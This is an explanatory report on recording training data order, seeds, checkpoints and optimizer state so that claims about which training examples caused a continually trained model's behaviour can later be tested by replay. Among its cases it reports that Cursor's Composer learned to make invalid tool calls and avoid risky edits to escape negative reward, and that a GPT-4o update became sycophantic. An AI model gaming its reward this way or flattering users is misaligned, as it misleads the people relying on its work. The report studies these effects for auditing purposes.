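# Keeping training records so that attribution claims about a continually trained model can be checked later

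## Why attribution claims about a continually trained model need records

Training data attribution aims to quantify the influence of individual training examples on a machine learning model's predictions (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*). An attribution claim is a statement that certain training examples caused a behaviour or contributed a stated amount to it. For instance, a developer might claim that a set of flattering conversations made its chatbot agree with users' mistakes. The direct check is to train the model again without those conversations and see whether the behaviour goes away. This check is rarely available for a model that keeps training on new data, so what anyone can establish later depends on what the developer recorded at the time.

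### What happens in one training step

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes these weights in small steps. In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights every day for a year, at 1,000 steps a day, with 512 training examples in each step.

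At each step the training software computes a loss for every example, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the text it should have produced. From the loss it computes a gradient, a list of 8 billion numbers, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Holding all 512 examples in memory at once is usually impractical, so the software in the invented training run works through 64 microbatches of 8 examples and adds up their gradients before it changes any weight.

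An optimizer then turns the summed gradient into an update. The simplest kind multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. The invented model uses AdamW, a common optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It uses both averages, called the optimizer state, to set the size of each change. Because the averages include gradients from earlier steps, removing one example from training changes the update at its own step and at every later one.

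A random number generator usually decides the order of the examples, and its seed, the number that starts it, determines all its draws. At intervals, the software also saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one step and any other state the developer chooses to keep. The same example can be used more than once, and each use at one step of one run is a separate occurrence. The invented model trains on 512,000 occurrences a day, or about 187 million in the year.

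How much does one occurrence move a given behaviour? Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from a first-order approximation. After one plain gradient step on a token u, with learning rate η, the log-probability of some other token o changes by roughly

η × (gradient of log p(o) · gradient of log p(u)),

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A positive value means that learning u made o more likely. Both gradients depend on the weights at that moment, so the same example can push a behaviour one way on day 10 and another way on day 300, and the final weights do not reveal which. Storing a full gradient for each occurrence would mean storing 8 billion numbers 187 million times. A gradient sketch, a short vector that approximately preserves these inner products, is the affordable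 substitute. (AdamW rescales the gradient, so for the invented model the formula is a rougher guide than for plain gradient steps.)

### Deployed models that train on their users

Continual training keeps updating a model on newly arriving data, with no fixed final dataset. Most chatbots do not learn during a conversation. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights, because developers do this kind of tuning in large rounds before release. Some companies have cut the interval between rounds to hours.

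Cursor, which makes a code editor, continually trains its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company does this by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward makes some outputs more likely and others less. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so training favours suggestions that users accept at least a quarter of the time. The method requires reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new checkpoint to users and gathers their responses for the next training step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

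In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new checkpoints as often as every five hours, each trained on billions of tokens from user interactions. They also report that the loop accidentally taught Composer two habits. The pipeline at first discarded interactions in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward, and Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The first habit is hard to attribute because its cause lay in the discarded interactions, which a record of the training data alone would not contain.

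ChatGPT changes more slowly, in separate releases. By May 2025, a year after launching GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, OpenAI had shipped five major updates to it. The April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and the model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) makes a cautious attribution claim that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" once combined, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift.

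### Causing a behaviour and containing similar text

The quickest way to connect an output with training data is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches several trillion training tokens and finds verbatim matches for an average response in about 4.5 seconds. A match shows that the text was in the data, but not that the model would have written something different without it, which is what a causal claim asserts. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) treats similarity and causal influence as separate criteria, and warns that resemblance to a text does not indicate that the model relied on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that its own similarity method does not establish influence, because that would require approximating what retraining would have produced.

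The sentences that mention a fact's entities may not be the main cause of a model's knowledge of that fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model trained on Wikipedia with another trained on the same text after some sentences were removed. For each of a set of facts, the removed sentences were those that mentioned both of its entities (Paris and France, say) and those that mentioned only one, if that entity was fairly rare. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, when it should have collapsed if the removed sentences were the main cause of the model's knowledge.

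The team then looked at facts that only the full model had learned and ranked training sentences with an influence function, which uses gradients to estimate how an output would change if an example had counted slightly less in training. On average, 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both entities, and 66% named just one. These percentages may not carry over, because the filter may have missed some phrasings and the models are far smaller than commercial ones. Still, a reader searching for sentences that state the fact would have overlooked most of the highest-ranked ones.

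Training data can also cause a behavior without containing any text that matches it. In subliminal learning, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a model prompted to act obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes shows the same obsession, although no sequence mentions a cat, so a word search would not find the cause. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so how widely it occurs is in dispute.

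After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and it kept spreading in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. Model outputs can become fine-tuning data, so the matching examples may have been both a result of the habit and a means of spreading it. The evidence that the habit began with the reward is good, though the report includes no training run that removed only the reward.

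### The retraining test and what stands in its way

Such a run is the reference test because saying that examples caused a behaviour means that the behaviour would have been absent or weaker without them, and retraining without them shows whether that is true. The alternative run is called the counterfactual, and a claim can specify it in more than one way. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, applies this test. In its experiments, removing the examples that the methods had singled out and retraining changed the model's factual predictions the most. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), a common measure for methods that need less compute, also relies on retraining. It is the rank correlation between a method's predicted effects of removing data and the effects observed after retraining, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Zhang and colleagues found that LDS cannot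 evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint, which is a drawback for anyone investigating the particular model that users received.

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation required. Measuring the effect of each example separately takes one retraining per example, which in the invented case could mean up to 187 million year-long runs. Testing a claim about a single group of examples takes only one alternative run, but if the group appeared early, that run repeats nearly 365,000 steps. If the daily training keeps the hardware busy all day, the repeat takes about a year on the same machines, and by then the live model has trained for another year. A continually trained model has no final version to test, so anyone making a claim has to name a checkpoint. The mathematics behind influence functions is also poorly justified here, because it assumes that training has settled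 at a minimum of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks rarely reach one even in ordinary training.

The original data may no longer exist, because users delete conversations, retention periods run out, and web pages change. The model that assigned the rewards may also have been replaced several times. Retraining on the remaining data therefore changes more than the disputed examples, so any difference in behaviour has several possible explanations.

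When a model trains on its own interactions with users, even a perfect archive lacks the data that a different version of the model would have produced. If Cursor had left some examples out of an update to Tab, the next checkpoint would have made somewhat different suggestions, and programmers would have accepted and rejected different ones. Jain explains that fresh data of this kind comes only from deploying the new model to users. An auditor can't deploy a model to last spring's users, working on the code they were writing then. The auditor can hold the later data fixed as it actually arrived, but that leaves out the examples' effect on that data.

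Two runs on the same data with different random seeds end with different weights and sometimes behave differently. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found the measured effect of leaving out one example to be highly sensitive to this variation. Their own full and filtered models started from identical weights but saw their data in independently chosen orders, and the team trained on a single seed, so an unknown part of the 3.2-point drop may come from the reordering. Training several models on each dataset would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of reordering, but it would take several times the compute. Fixing the seeds helps, though the arithmetic can still differ slightly between machines. A run is bitwise reproducible only if running it again gives exactly the same bits.

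Records let an auditor test an attribution claim without repeating the whole training run. Suppose, in the invented example, the developer claims that 4,000 occurrences on day 200 made the day 230 checkpoint more inclined to agree with users' mistakes. With the checkpoint and optimizer state from the end of day 199, and the data and seeds for the next 31 days, an auditor can replay that stretch, meaning run the recorded steps again on the recorded data in the recorded order, once with the 4,000 occurrences and once without them. Each replay takes 31,000 steps, compared with 230,000 from day 1. The auditor can't do this if the developer kept only the latest weights. A state hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, optimizer state and data at one step, lets the auditor confirm that the replay starts from the state the developer actually used.

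### Who needs the claim checked

An alignment auditor examines whether a model has picked up aims or habits that its developer did not intend. The auditor also has to test the developer's explanation of a behaviour, and the developer may have reasons to prefer a harmless one. The auditor would ask whether the behaviour would have appeared without the data in question, and whether the evidence would convince someone who does not take the developer's word for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer has the model and the details of its training, while an outside party can attribute behaviour only as far as the developer's disclosures allow. They add that the task largely breaks down without the training data. Some audits have a narrower aim. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, sets out to find which document best supports the knowledge in a response. Its ranking method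 can address that question without any retraining, but the answer does not settle whether the document produced the response.

An incident investigator starts with a harm and a date. They first look for the update that introduced the behaviour, which requires the checkpoints from just before and after it. They then ask whether a small group of users supplied the data, or whether several changes caused the harm only in combination, as OpenAI suspected of its April 2025 update. Testing a combination requires applying the changes separately and together from the same starting point.

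The developer mostly wants to know what to remove and whether the removal will last. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the source of the goblin habit, and it had the habit when it came out even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. In the invented example, a new round of training begins every morning, partly on conversations with the previous day's model. Each day spent looking for the cause therefore adds another 512,000 occurrences, some of which may already contain the fault.

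## Stating the claim and listing the records it needs

An invented example of an attribution claim is that 4,000 occurrences on day 200 made the day 230 checkpoint more inclined to agree with users' mistakes. The counterfactual is the same training without those occurrences, but more than one run fits that description. Removing examples leaves gaps in the batches, and the resulting weights depend on how the software handles them.

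### Three ways to remove an example

The auditor can keep every slot in every microbatch and give the removed examples zero weight, so that whatever is in their slots adds nothing to the gradient. If the 4,000 occurrences are spread evenly across day 200, each step loses 4 of its 512 examples. The other 508 keep the same positions, random draws, learning rate and step number as in the real run.

The auditor can instead drop the examples from their batches, which leaves some microbatches with seven examples rather than eight. The steps keep their numbers and the remaining examples keep their order, but the arrays change shape, so the hardware may add numbers in a different order. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, this can change the gradient slightly. Random draws that the software makes for a whole microbatch may also fall on different examples.

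Repacking closes the gaps by moving the remaining examples forward into new, full batches. The result is similar to what a developer would have had by filtering the data before training. Day 200 now has 508,000 examples, enough for 992 full steps with 96 examples left over, compared with 1,000 steps on the real day. From the first gap onwards, the model trains on examples alongside different neighbours and at a different point in its training. If the learning rate follows a schedule, it also differs for those examples.

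Two smaller rules also need settling. The first is whether the software averages or sums the loss over the examples present. With averaging, removing 4 of 512 examples raises the weight of each remaining one by about 0.8%, whereas with summing, the remaining gradients keep their size. The second is whether to run or skip steps that lose all their examples. If the 4,000 occurrences had arrived one after another from the start of a step, seven whole steps would be empty. Running those steps would give different weights from skipping them, because even when the gradient is zero, AdamW's running averages shrink and its weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

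### An experiment with exact removal

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025, revised 2026) built and tested zero-weight removal for a related purpose, which was to let a developer who is asked to delete someone's data rebuild exactly the model that training would have produced without it. The paper first defines that counterfactual training run. Every slot, seed, learning rate and step boundary stays the same, the removed slots get zero weight, and the software sums the losses and skips any step left empty.

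Before the run starts, the training software writes a plan that lists each microbatch's examples in order, its seed, its learning rate and the optimizer step it belongs to. Training follows the plan, resetting the random number generators at every microbatch and using only settings that make the arithmetic repeatable. To carry out a deletion, the software finds the latest checkpoint from before training used any of the deleted examples and runs the rest of the plan twice from there. The reference run, which the paper calls the oracle, puts a fixed dummy sequence with zero weight in each deleted slot. The replay does the same, but reads from a new data store that omits the deleted examples. The test passes if the two runs end with the same bits in every weight and in the optimizer state. A further check replays the plan with no deletion and compares the result with the original run.

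Abdullah X ran this on three public models, each on a single GPU. Pythia 160M, with 162 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text for 1,266 steps, and the experiment deleted training examples in four patterns. For Pythia 2.8B, with about 2.8 billion weights, it deleted a random 5% of the examples. Llama 3.2 1B trained on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, and the experiment deleted 400 of the 4,000 examples. Every replay, with or without deletions, exactly matched its reference run in weights and optimizer state.

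The experiment on Pythia 160M also tested dropping and repacking from the same checkpoints. The table gives each resulting model's distance from the reference run, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences across all weights.

| Examples removed | Steps run from the checkpoint | Zero weight | Dropped | Repacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in the run | 1,266 | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
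| 203, in the middle | 1,016 | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 516 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 1,266 | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

All three methods used the same remaining data, so these distances come only from how the software handled the gaps. A distance of 3.2 means that a weight typically differs by about 0.00025. Dropping 20 early examples moved the model about as far from the reference as dropping 1,013 scattered ones, which suggests that the distance depended much less on the number of removed examples than on small numerical differences that grew over the following steps. Abdullah X uses the distances only to show that the models are not equal. The paper does not compare how the dropped and repacked models behave, so we don't know whether an auditor who repacked the data would reach a different verdict on a particular behaviour. But if the effect being checked is small, an auditor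 who repacks will have trouble distinguishing it from the effect of rearranging the batches.

The exact match between the replay and the reference run shows that the records and the reduced data store are enough to reproduce the reference run. It is weaker evidence that the reference run removes the examples properly, because the two runs share most of the code that carries out a training step. If a fault in that code gave the dummy sequences a small weight instead of zero, both runs would train on the dummies in the same way and end with identical bits, but neither would be the counterfactual run. To check the removal itself, an auditor needs something else, such as a training step that another team has written independently. A check that takes less work is to change the text in a zero-weight slot and confirm that the gradient stays the same.

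The experiment is also limited in other ways. The original runs took less than an hour each, with one seed per model, and the matches hold only for the same software and the same type of hardware. Training an 8-billion-parameter model would normally involve many GPUs, which have to add their partial results in a fixed order, and Abdullah X has not shown exact replay in that setting.

Even an exact removal may leave the behaviour almost unchanged. For the Llama model, the average probability of the correct answer to questions about the 400 deleted examples was 0.168 with them and 0.167 without them. Abdullah X draws no conclusion about forgetting from this, because the model wasn't measured before fine-tuning and the training may never have taught it those facts. For the same reason, an auditor checking an attribution claim should measure the behaviour at the start and end of the stretch,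 and confirm that it changed, before asking which examples caused it.

### This run or an average run

A claim can concern the particular model that users received or what the training procedure tends to produce. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why the choice matters. If training involves chance, the expected squared error of a prediction about the effect of changing the data has two parts:

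(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcomes.

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The variance comes from the initial weights, the data order and other random choices, so no prediction based on the data alone can remove it. Fixing all of those choices eliminates the variance, and the question becomes how this one model would have differed if it had been trained on different data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution.

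Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, instead estimate the average effect over many possible orderings of the data, because the effect on any single run may be noisy and idiosyncratic. Averaging makes sense for a developer deciding which kind of data to exclude from future training, since the next run will have a different order anyway. It suits an incident investigation less well, because the harm came from one particular checkpoint. Ilyas and Engstrom add that a perfect single-model method could also give the average, by repeating its predictions over several seeds, but a perfect estimate of the average may be a poor guide to any one model.

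The claim should also identify the training updates in which an example was used, as well as the example itself. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that a method that follows every training step will almost certainly give two identical examples different scores if training used them at different times. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as the change in the final loss if one example had been absent from one update. Deleting one of several near-identical examples is likely to have no effect even when the copies matter a great deal together, as *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) observes. If the flattering conversations of day 200 follow a few common patterns, testing them one at a time could show no effect for any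 of them, so the claim should treat them as a group.

### A template for a checkable claim

A claim that others can check specifies five things: the occurrences, the counterfactual, the checkpoint, the measured behaviour and the stretch of training. Such a claim about the invented model might read as follows.

*Over the stretch from the end of day 199 to the end of day 230, the 4,000 listed occurrences raised the agreement score of the day 230 checkpoint by at least 0.2, compared with a run that gives those occurrences zero weight and keeps everything else as recorded.*

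| Part of the claim | Entry for the invented model | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | A list of 4,000 steps and slots on day 200 | Nobody knows whether copies from other days count |
| Counterfactual | Zero weight in those slots; recorded order, seeds, learning rates and later data; summed losses; empty steps skipped | Two auditors build two different models |
| Checkpoint | The end of day 230, with its state hash | The developer can pick whichever day suits the claim |
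| Behaviour | Agreement score over 500 fixed prompts, each containing a user's mistake | Each side tests different prompts |
| Stretch | End of day 199 to end of day 230, or 31,000 steps | The claim seems to cover similar conversations from earlier months |

The agreement score in this example is the average log-probability of a reply that accepts the mistake, minus that of a reply that corrects it. The gradient-based methods below need a measure that changes smoothly with the weights, a condition that *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. A count of agreeing replies doesn't meet this condition, because it stays constant until a reply switches between correcting the mistake and accepting it. A count is easier to explain, though, and an auditor can report one after a replay.

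Small differences between smooth measures can matter too. The gradient of a token's log-probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, replaced it with the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which lacks this factor. In one of their tests on invented facts, the change moved a document that taught the relevant fact from 582nd place among 1,000 to first. An auditor who selects the measure after seeing the rankings therefore has considerable freedom to choose the answer, and fixing the measure in the claim prevents this.

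The stretch of training matters because the same kind of text can have different effects at different times. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found that general text contributed a lot early in the training of a small language model, whatever the task, while text related to the task dominated later. A claim about days 200 to 230 doesn't cover similar conversations on day 150, because their effect is already in the starting state of both runs.

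The counterfactual in the template holds the conversations of days 201 to 230 fixed. A claim that lets them change along with the model describes a different run, and testing it requires records of how the model helped produce its own data. The claim includes a threshold of 0.2 so that it can be proved wrong. If a replay shows a rise of 0.05, the claim as stated is wrong, even though the occurrences had some effect.

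### What each attribution method needs

Replaying the stretch of training with and without the 4,000 occurrences tests one claim about one group. To find a suspicious group among millions of occurrences, an auditor needs a method that scores all of them without rerunning training for each one. The five methods below differ in what their scores estimate and which records they need.

Influence functions need the least. The score of a training example z for a measured behaviour f is

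∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ),

where θ stands for the final weights, ∇ for a gradient and ℓ for the training loss. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The calculation takes one checkpoint and the training data, and it ignores both the order of the data and the optimizer. The assumption that training has settled at a minimum is especially doubtful under continual training, as Bae and colleagues explain, because later training may have undone what the model learned from the earliest data. A conversation on day 2 and an identical one on day 200 get the same score.

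TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, follows the loss during training. In its ideal form it credits an example with the drop in the test loss at every step that used the example. Doing so means knowing the weights at each of those steps, so the practical version sums over saved checkpoints i:

Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′),

where z′ is the test example, wᵢ the weights at checkpoint i and ηᵢ the learning rate. It needs the checkpoints, the learning rates and the text. The practical formula has no place for the date of an occurrence, so a conversation from day 200 also earns credit at the day 50 checkpoint, before the model had seen it. With a record of the data order, an auditor can restrict the sum to the first checkpoint after each use.

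SOURCE, from Bae and colleagues, divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For an example in the first of two segments, the score is, up to a constant,

∇f(θ) · S₂ r₁, with S₂ = exp(−η₂K₂H₂).

Here r₁ is the estimated effect of the example on the weights by the end of its own segment, and S₂ determines how much of that effect remains after the K₂ steps of the next segment, which has average learning rate η₂ and average Hessian H₂. The effect fades fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. In the invented example, day 200 could be the first segment and days 201 to 230 the second. The auditor needs a few checkpoints (Bae and colleagues used six), the learning rates and the segment in which each example was used, but not the exact step. The approximation is less accurate if the data change a lot within a segment. Shorter segments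 help but require more checkpoints. The largest model in the paper's experiments had about 120 million weights, far fewer than the model in the invented example.

In-Run Data Shapley, the method of Wang and colleagues, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. The rule averages how much an example adds when it joins each possible group of the others. Applying it to whole training runs would take a great many retrainings, so Wang and colleagues apply it to one step at a time. To first order, an example's share of the drop in the test loss at step t is then simply

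ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z),

which is also the first-order form of ideal TracIn. The software calculates the shares while training is under way, so it does not have to store the weights of every step. However, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, the test examples must exist before training starts. The invented developer would have needed the agreement prompts ready on day 200, a month before anyone had a reason to write them. The formula above is for plain gradient steps. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a version for Adam, from which AdamW descends, that replaces the training example's gradient with the direction in which it moves the weights.

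TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley both divide the change in loss during the real run among the training examples. They compute each term using the real run's weights, so they do not account for how removing an example would have changed the weights, and therefore the gradients, at later steps. Their scores are useful for ranking examples that may have influenced the model, but they do not estimate the outcome of a run without those examples.

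MAGIC does estimate that outcome. Ilyas and Engstrom attach a weight to the loss of every example, equal to 1 in the real run, and calculate how the final behaviour would respond to a tiny change in each weight. Writing βᵢ for the response to the weight of example i, they predict that removing a group changes the behaviour by

−Σ βᵢ, summed over the removed examples.

The zero-weight removal described above sets a weight to 0 and keeps everything else fixed. To apply it to occurrences, the auditor gives each use of an example its own weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that a single calculation covers every possible group for one measured behaviour.

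MAGIC computes the βᵢ by working backwards through training, differentiating through each update. At every step it loads the weights, both of AdamW's running averages and the batch. Saving all of these states is rarely practical, so Engstrom and colleagues save some and recreate the rest by replaying training, which works only if training is deterministic. The auditor can choose how many states to keep. For the 31,000-step stretch, holding roughly 100 at a time would mean running the stretch about four times. In practice, the full calculation takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself, for each measured behaviour.

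MAGIC also requires the effects of small changes in the example weights to vary smoothly, and many standard training setups do not meet this requirement. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that whether the results are valid depends on the training recipe, and that over a full run, the quantity carried backwards through the steps can grow too large for the computer to represent. A developer who wants to use MAGIC after an incident should therefore test its training setup beforehand, because good records will not help if the setup is unsuitable.

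Deng and colleagues measured how much it matters if a method ignores the optimizer. They retrained without single occurrences and compared the results with two estimates, one that treated training as plain gradient steps and one that followed AdamW's running averages. For GPT-2, a small language model, at the lowest learning rate they tried, following AdamW raised the estimate's rank correlation with the retraining results from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2 1B at the highest learning rate, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28, so matching the optimizer helps but does not make the estimate reliable everywhere. They note that the batches and learning rates are easy to match by replaying the recorded training log, which is possible only if a log was kept.

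| Method | What it estimates | Weights and optimizer state | Data and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replays, with and without the examples | The recorded run under the stated counterfactual | Full state at the start of the stretch | All data in order, batch boundaries, seeds, learning rates, software and hardware versions |
| Influence functions | The best-fitting weights without the example | Weights of one checkpoint | Training data, in any order |
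| TracIn, checkpoint version | Shares of the real run's drop in loss | Weights of several checkpoints | Text of the examples, learning rates; order if dates matter |
| SOURCE | The average effect of removal from one segment | Weights of a few checkpoints per segment | Data by segment, learning rates, number of steps |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Shares of the real run's drop in loss, step by step | None stored, if the software calculates the shares during training | Test examples chosen before training |
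| MAGIC | The recorded run with zero weight on the examples | Full state at every step, saved or recreated | The same as for two replays, plus a smooth training setup |

The records for two exact replays support more uses than the table suggests. Replaying a stretch bit for bit recreates the weights and optimizer state at every step, so an auditor can save extra checkpoints for TracIn or SOURCE, or calculate In-Run Data Shapley for prompts chosen after the original training. If the replay drifts from the original, the scores describe a slightly different run. A developer who keeps only occasional checkpoints, without the data order or the optimizer state, can still use influence functions, the checkpoint version of TracIn and SOURCE, but cannot check their estimates against the original run.

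## Recording data order, batch boundaries and random seeds

Suppose the developer of the invented model keeps every conversation from the year of training but doesn't record their order. An auditor can still search the text, but can't repeat any training step, because nobody knows which 512 examples belong in it. The order and grouping of examples, the learning rate and the random draws all alter the update, so a list of the dataset's contents is not enough to reproduce it.

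### Why the same data can give different weights

Take two batches, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B at the starting weights. If training takes a plain gradient step on A and then one on B, it computes B's gradient at weights that A has already moved. In the opposite order, A's gradient is the one that shifts. To a first approximation, the two final sets of weights differ by

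η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where η is the learning rate. One swap usually makes a tiny difference, but every later gradient depends on the changed weights. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of how training history affects a model, treat data order as a cause of its own, separate from the optimizer's running averages.

*Commute Your Domains* (2025) reports that changing only the order of the datasets changed the results of multilingual training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same fixed sequences, once in random order and three times in orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same broad phases, but the smaller ones trained less stably in random order. The differences between orders shrank in larger models, so order may matter little to the overall quality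 of a model with 8 billion weights. But an attribution check concerns one particular set of weights and often a small effect, so even a modest change from reordering can interfere with the check. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) approximates the weights that another order would have produced, because finding them exactly requires retraining.

How examples are grouped into batches matters even if the order stays random. If the software averages the loss over the tokens in a batch, a token counts for more in a batch of short examples than in a batch of long ones. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) measured the effect of grouping in language models trained on encoded speech. Grouping recordings of similar length in the first pass through the data lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 31.86 to 31.68. Presenting those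 groups from short to long then raised it by 0.12. The gain from grouping appeared only when the loss was averaged over the batch.

If the learning rate follows a schedule, an example used at the wrong step also gets the wrong rate. Some training methods also use random numbers, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. An ordinary random number generator produces its numbers in sequence, so one extra draw shifts all the later ones. Abdullah X avoids this by resetting the generators at every microbatch.

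A missing order record can make a training run unusable for attribution research. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and its order for several seeds. It had to leave out one seed because the released files lacked that seed's data indices.

### A 32-byte record for each microbatch

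In the deletion experiments described earlier, Abdullah X wrote two files during training. The log has a fixed 32-byte record for each microbatch, and the manifest lists the identifiers of the examples in each microbatch, in order. The table shows the log record filled in for the 17th of 64 microbatches in step 199,418 of the invented model's training, on day 200.

| Field | Bytes | Invented entry | Purpose |
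|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier tag | 8 | 9f3c61a04be2d715 | Short fingerprint of the ordered identifiers, for matching the record to the manifest |
| Seed | 8 | 5d0e91c72ab4f368 | Restarts the random number generators for this microbatch |
| Learning rate | 4 | 0.00002 | The value that the optimizer used |
| Optimizer step | 4 | 199,418 | Assigns the microbatch to an update |
| Microbatch length | 2 | 8 | Number of examples, as a check on the manifest |
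| Flags | 2 | 0 | Would mark the last microbatch before an update; this is not the last |
| Checksum | 4 | 5e1b07c4 | Exposes accidental damage to the record |

The hypothetical manifest entry for the same microbatch is 71820455, 71820019, 71833706, 71801288, 71827940, 71819963, 71805517, 71830102. If the third identifier belongs to one of the 4,000 disputed occurrences, the auditor sets the weight of slot 3 to zero and leaves the other seven slots unchanged.

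The record stores the learning rate as a 32-bit number. The plan Abdullah X wrote before training had already rounded the value to that precision, so the original run and the replay used exactly the same number. SHA-256, a standard fingerprint function, derives each microbatch seed from a base seed and the microbatch's position. The record also stores the seeds, which takes 8 bytes, so that the auditor doesn't have to reproduce this rule.

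Before a replay, the software checks each record's length and checksum, compares the tag with the manifest, and verifies a SHA-256 fingerprint of each file. The checksum and the 8-byte tag catch accidental errors but give little protection against someone who rewrites the log, because that person can recalculate both.

The measured sizes are small next to a checkpoint containing the weights and optimizer state.

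| Run | Microbatches | Log | Manifest | Both files as a share of one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5,064 | 162 kB | 1.13 MB | 0.200% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 20,256 | 648 kB | 3.45 MB | 0.037% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,500 | 80 kB | 0.88 MB | 0.019% |

These percentages leave out every checkpoint after the first, as well as the training text, which every replay needs. Later checkpoints shorten the replay if the first removed example comes well into the run, as in two of the six deletion tests. The other four replays started from the first checkpoint. Abdullah X gives no figure for total storage. The percentages also depend on run length, because the log grows with every microbatch while checkpoint size stays the same. The longest of these runs had 1,266 steps, little more than a day of the invented training.

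The identifiers take up most of the space. In the Llama run, which also put 8 examples in each microbatch, the manifest used about 350 bytes per microbatch. At that rate, the invented model's 64,000 microbatches a day would need about 22 MB for the manifest and 2 MB for the log. Shorter identifiers would reduce this. The developer should choose identifiers carefully, because one that points to a user may itself be personal data.

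### Computing the order from a seed

A developer can also store a rule that generates the order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. They designed the training so that outsiders could replay any step. Three random number generators determine the order of the 332 million documents.

The first generator starts from the training seed and picks the source of the next document, such as web pages, code or mathematics. The second shuffles each source's shards, the files the developer has split it into. Its seed combines the training seed, a fingerprint of the source's name and the number of the current pass through the data. The third shuffles the documents inside each shard, using a seed that combines the same three values with the shard. The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash because Python's built-in hash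 can change each time the program starts, which would silently change the order.

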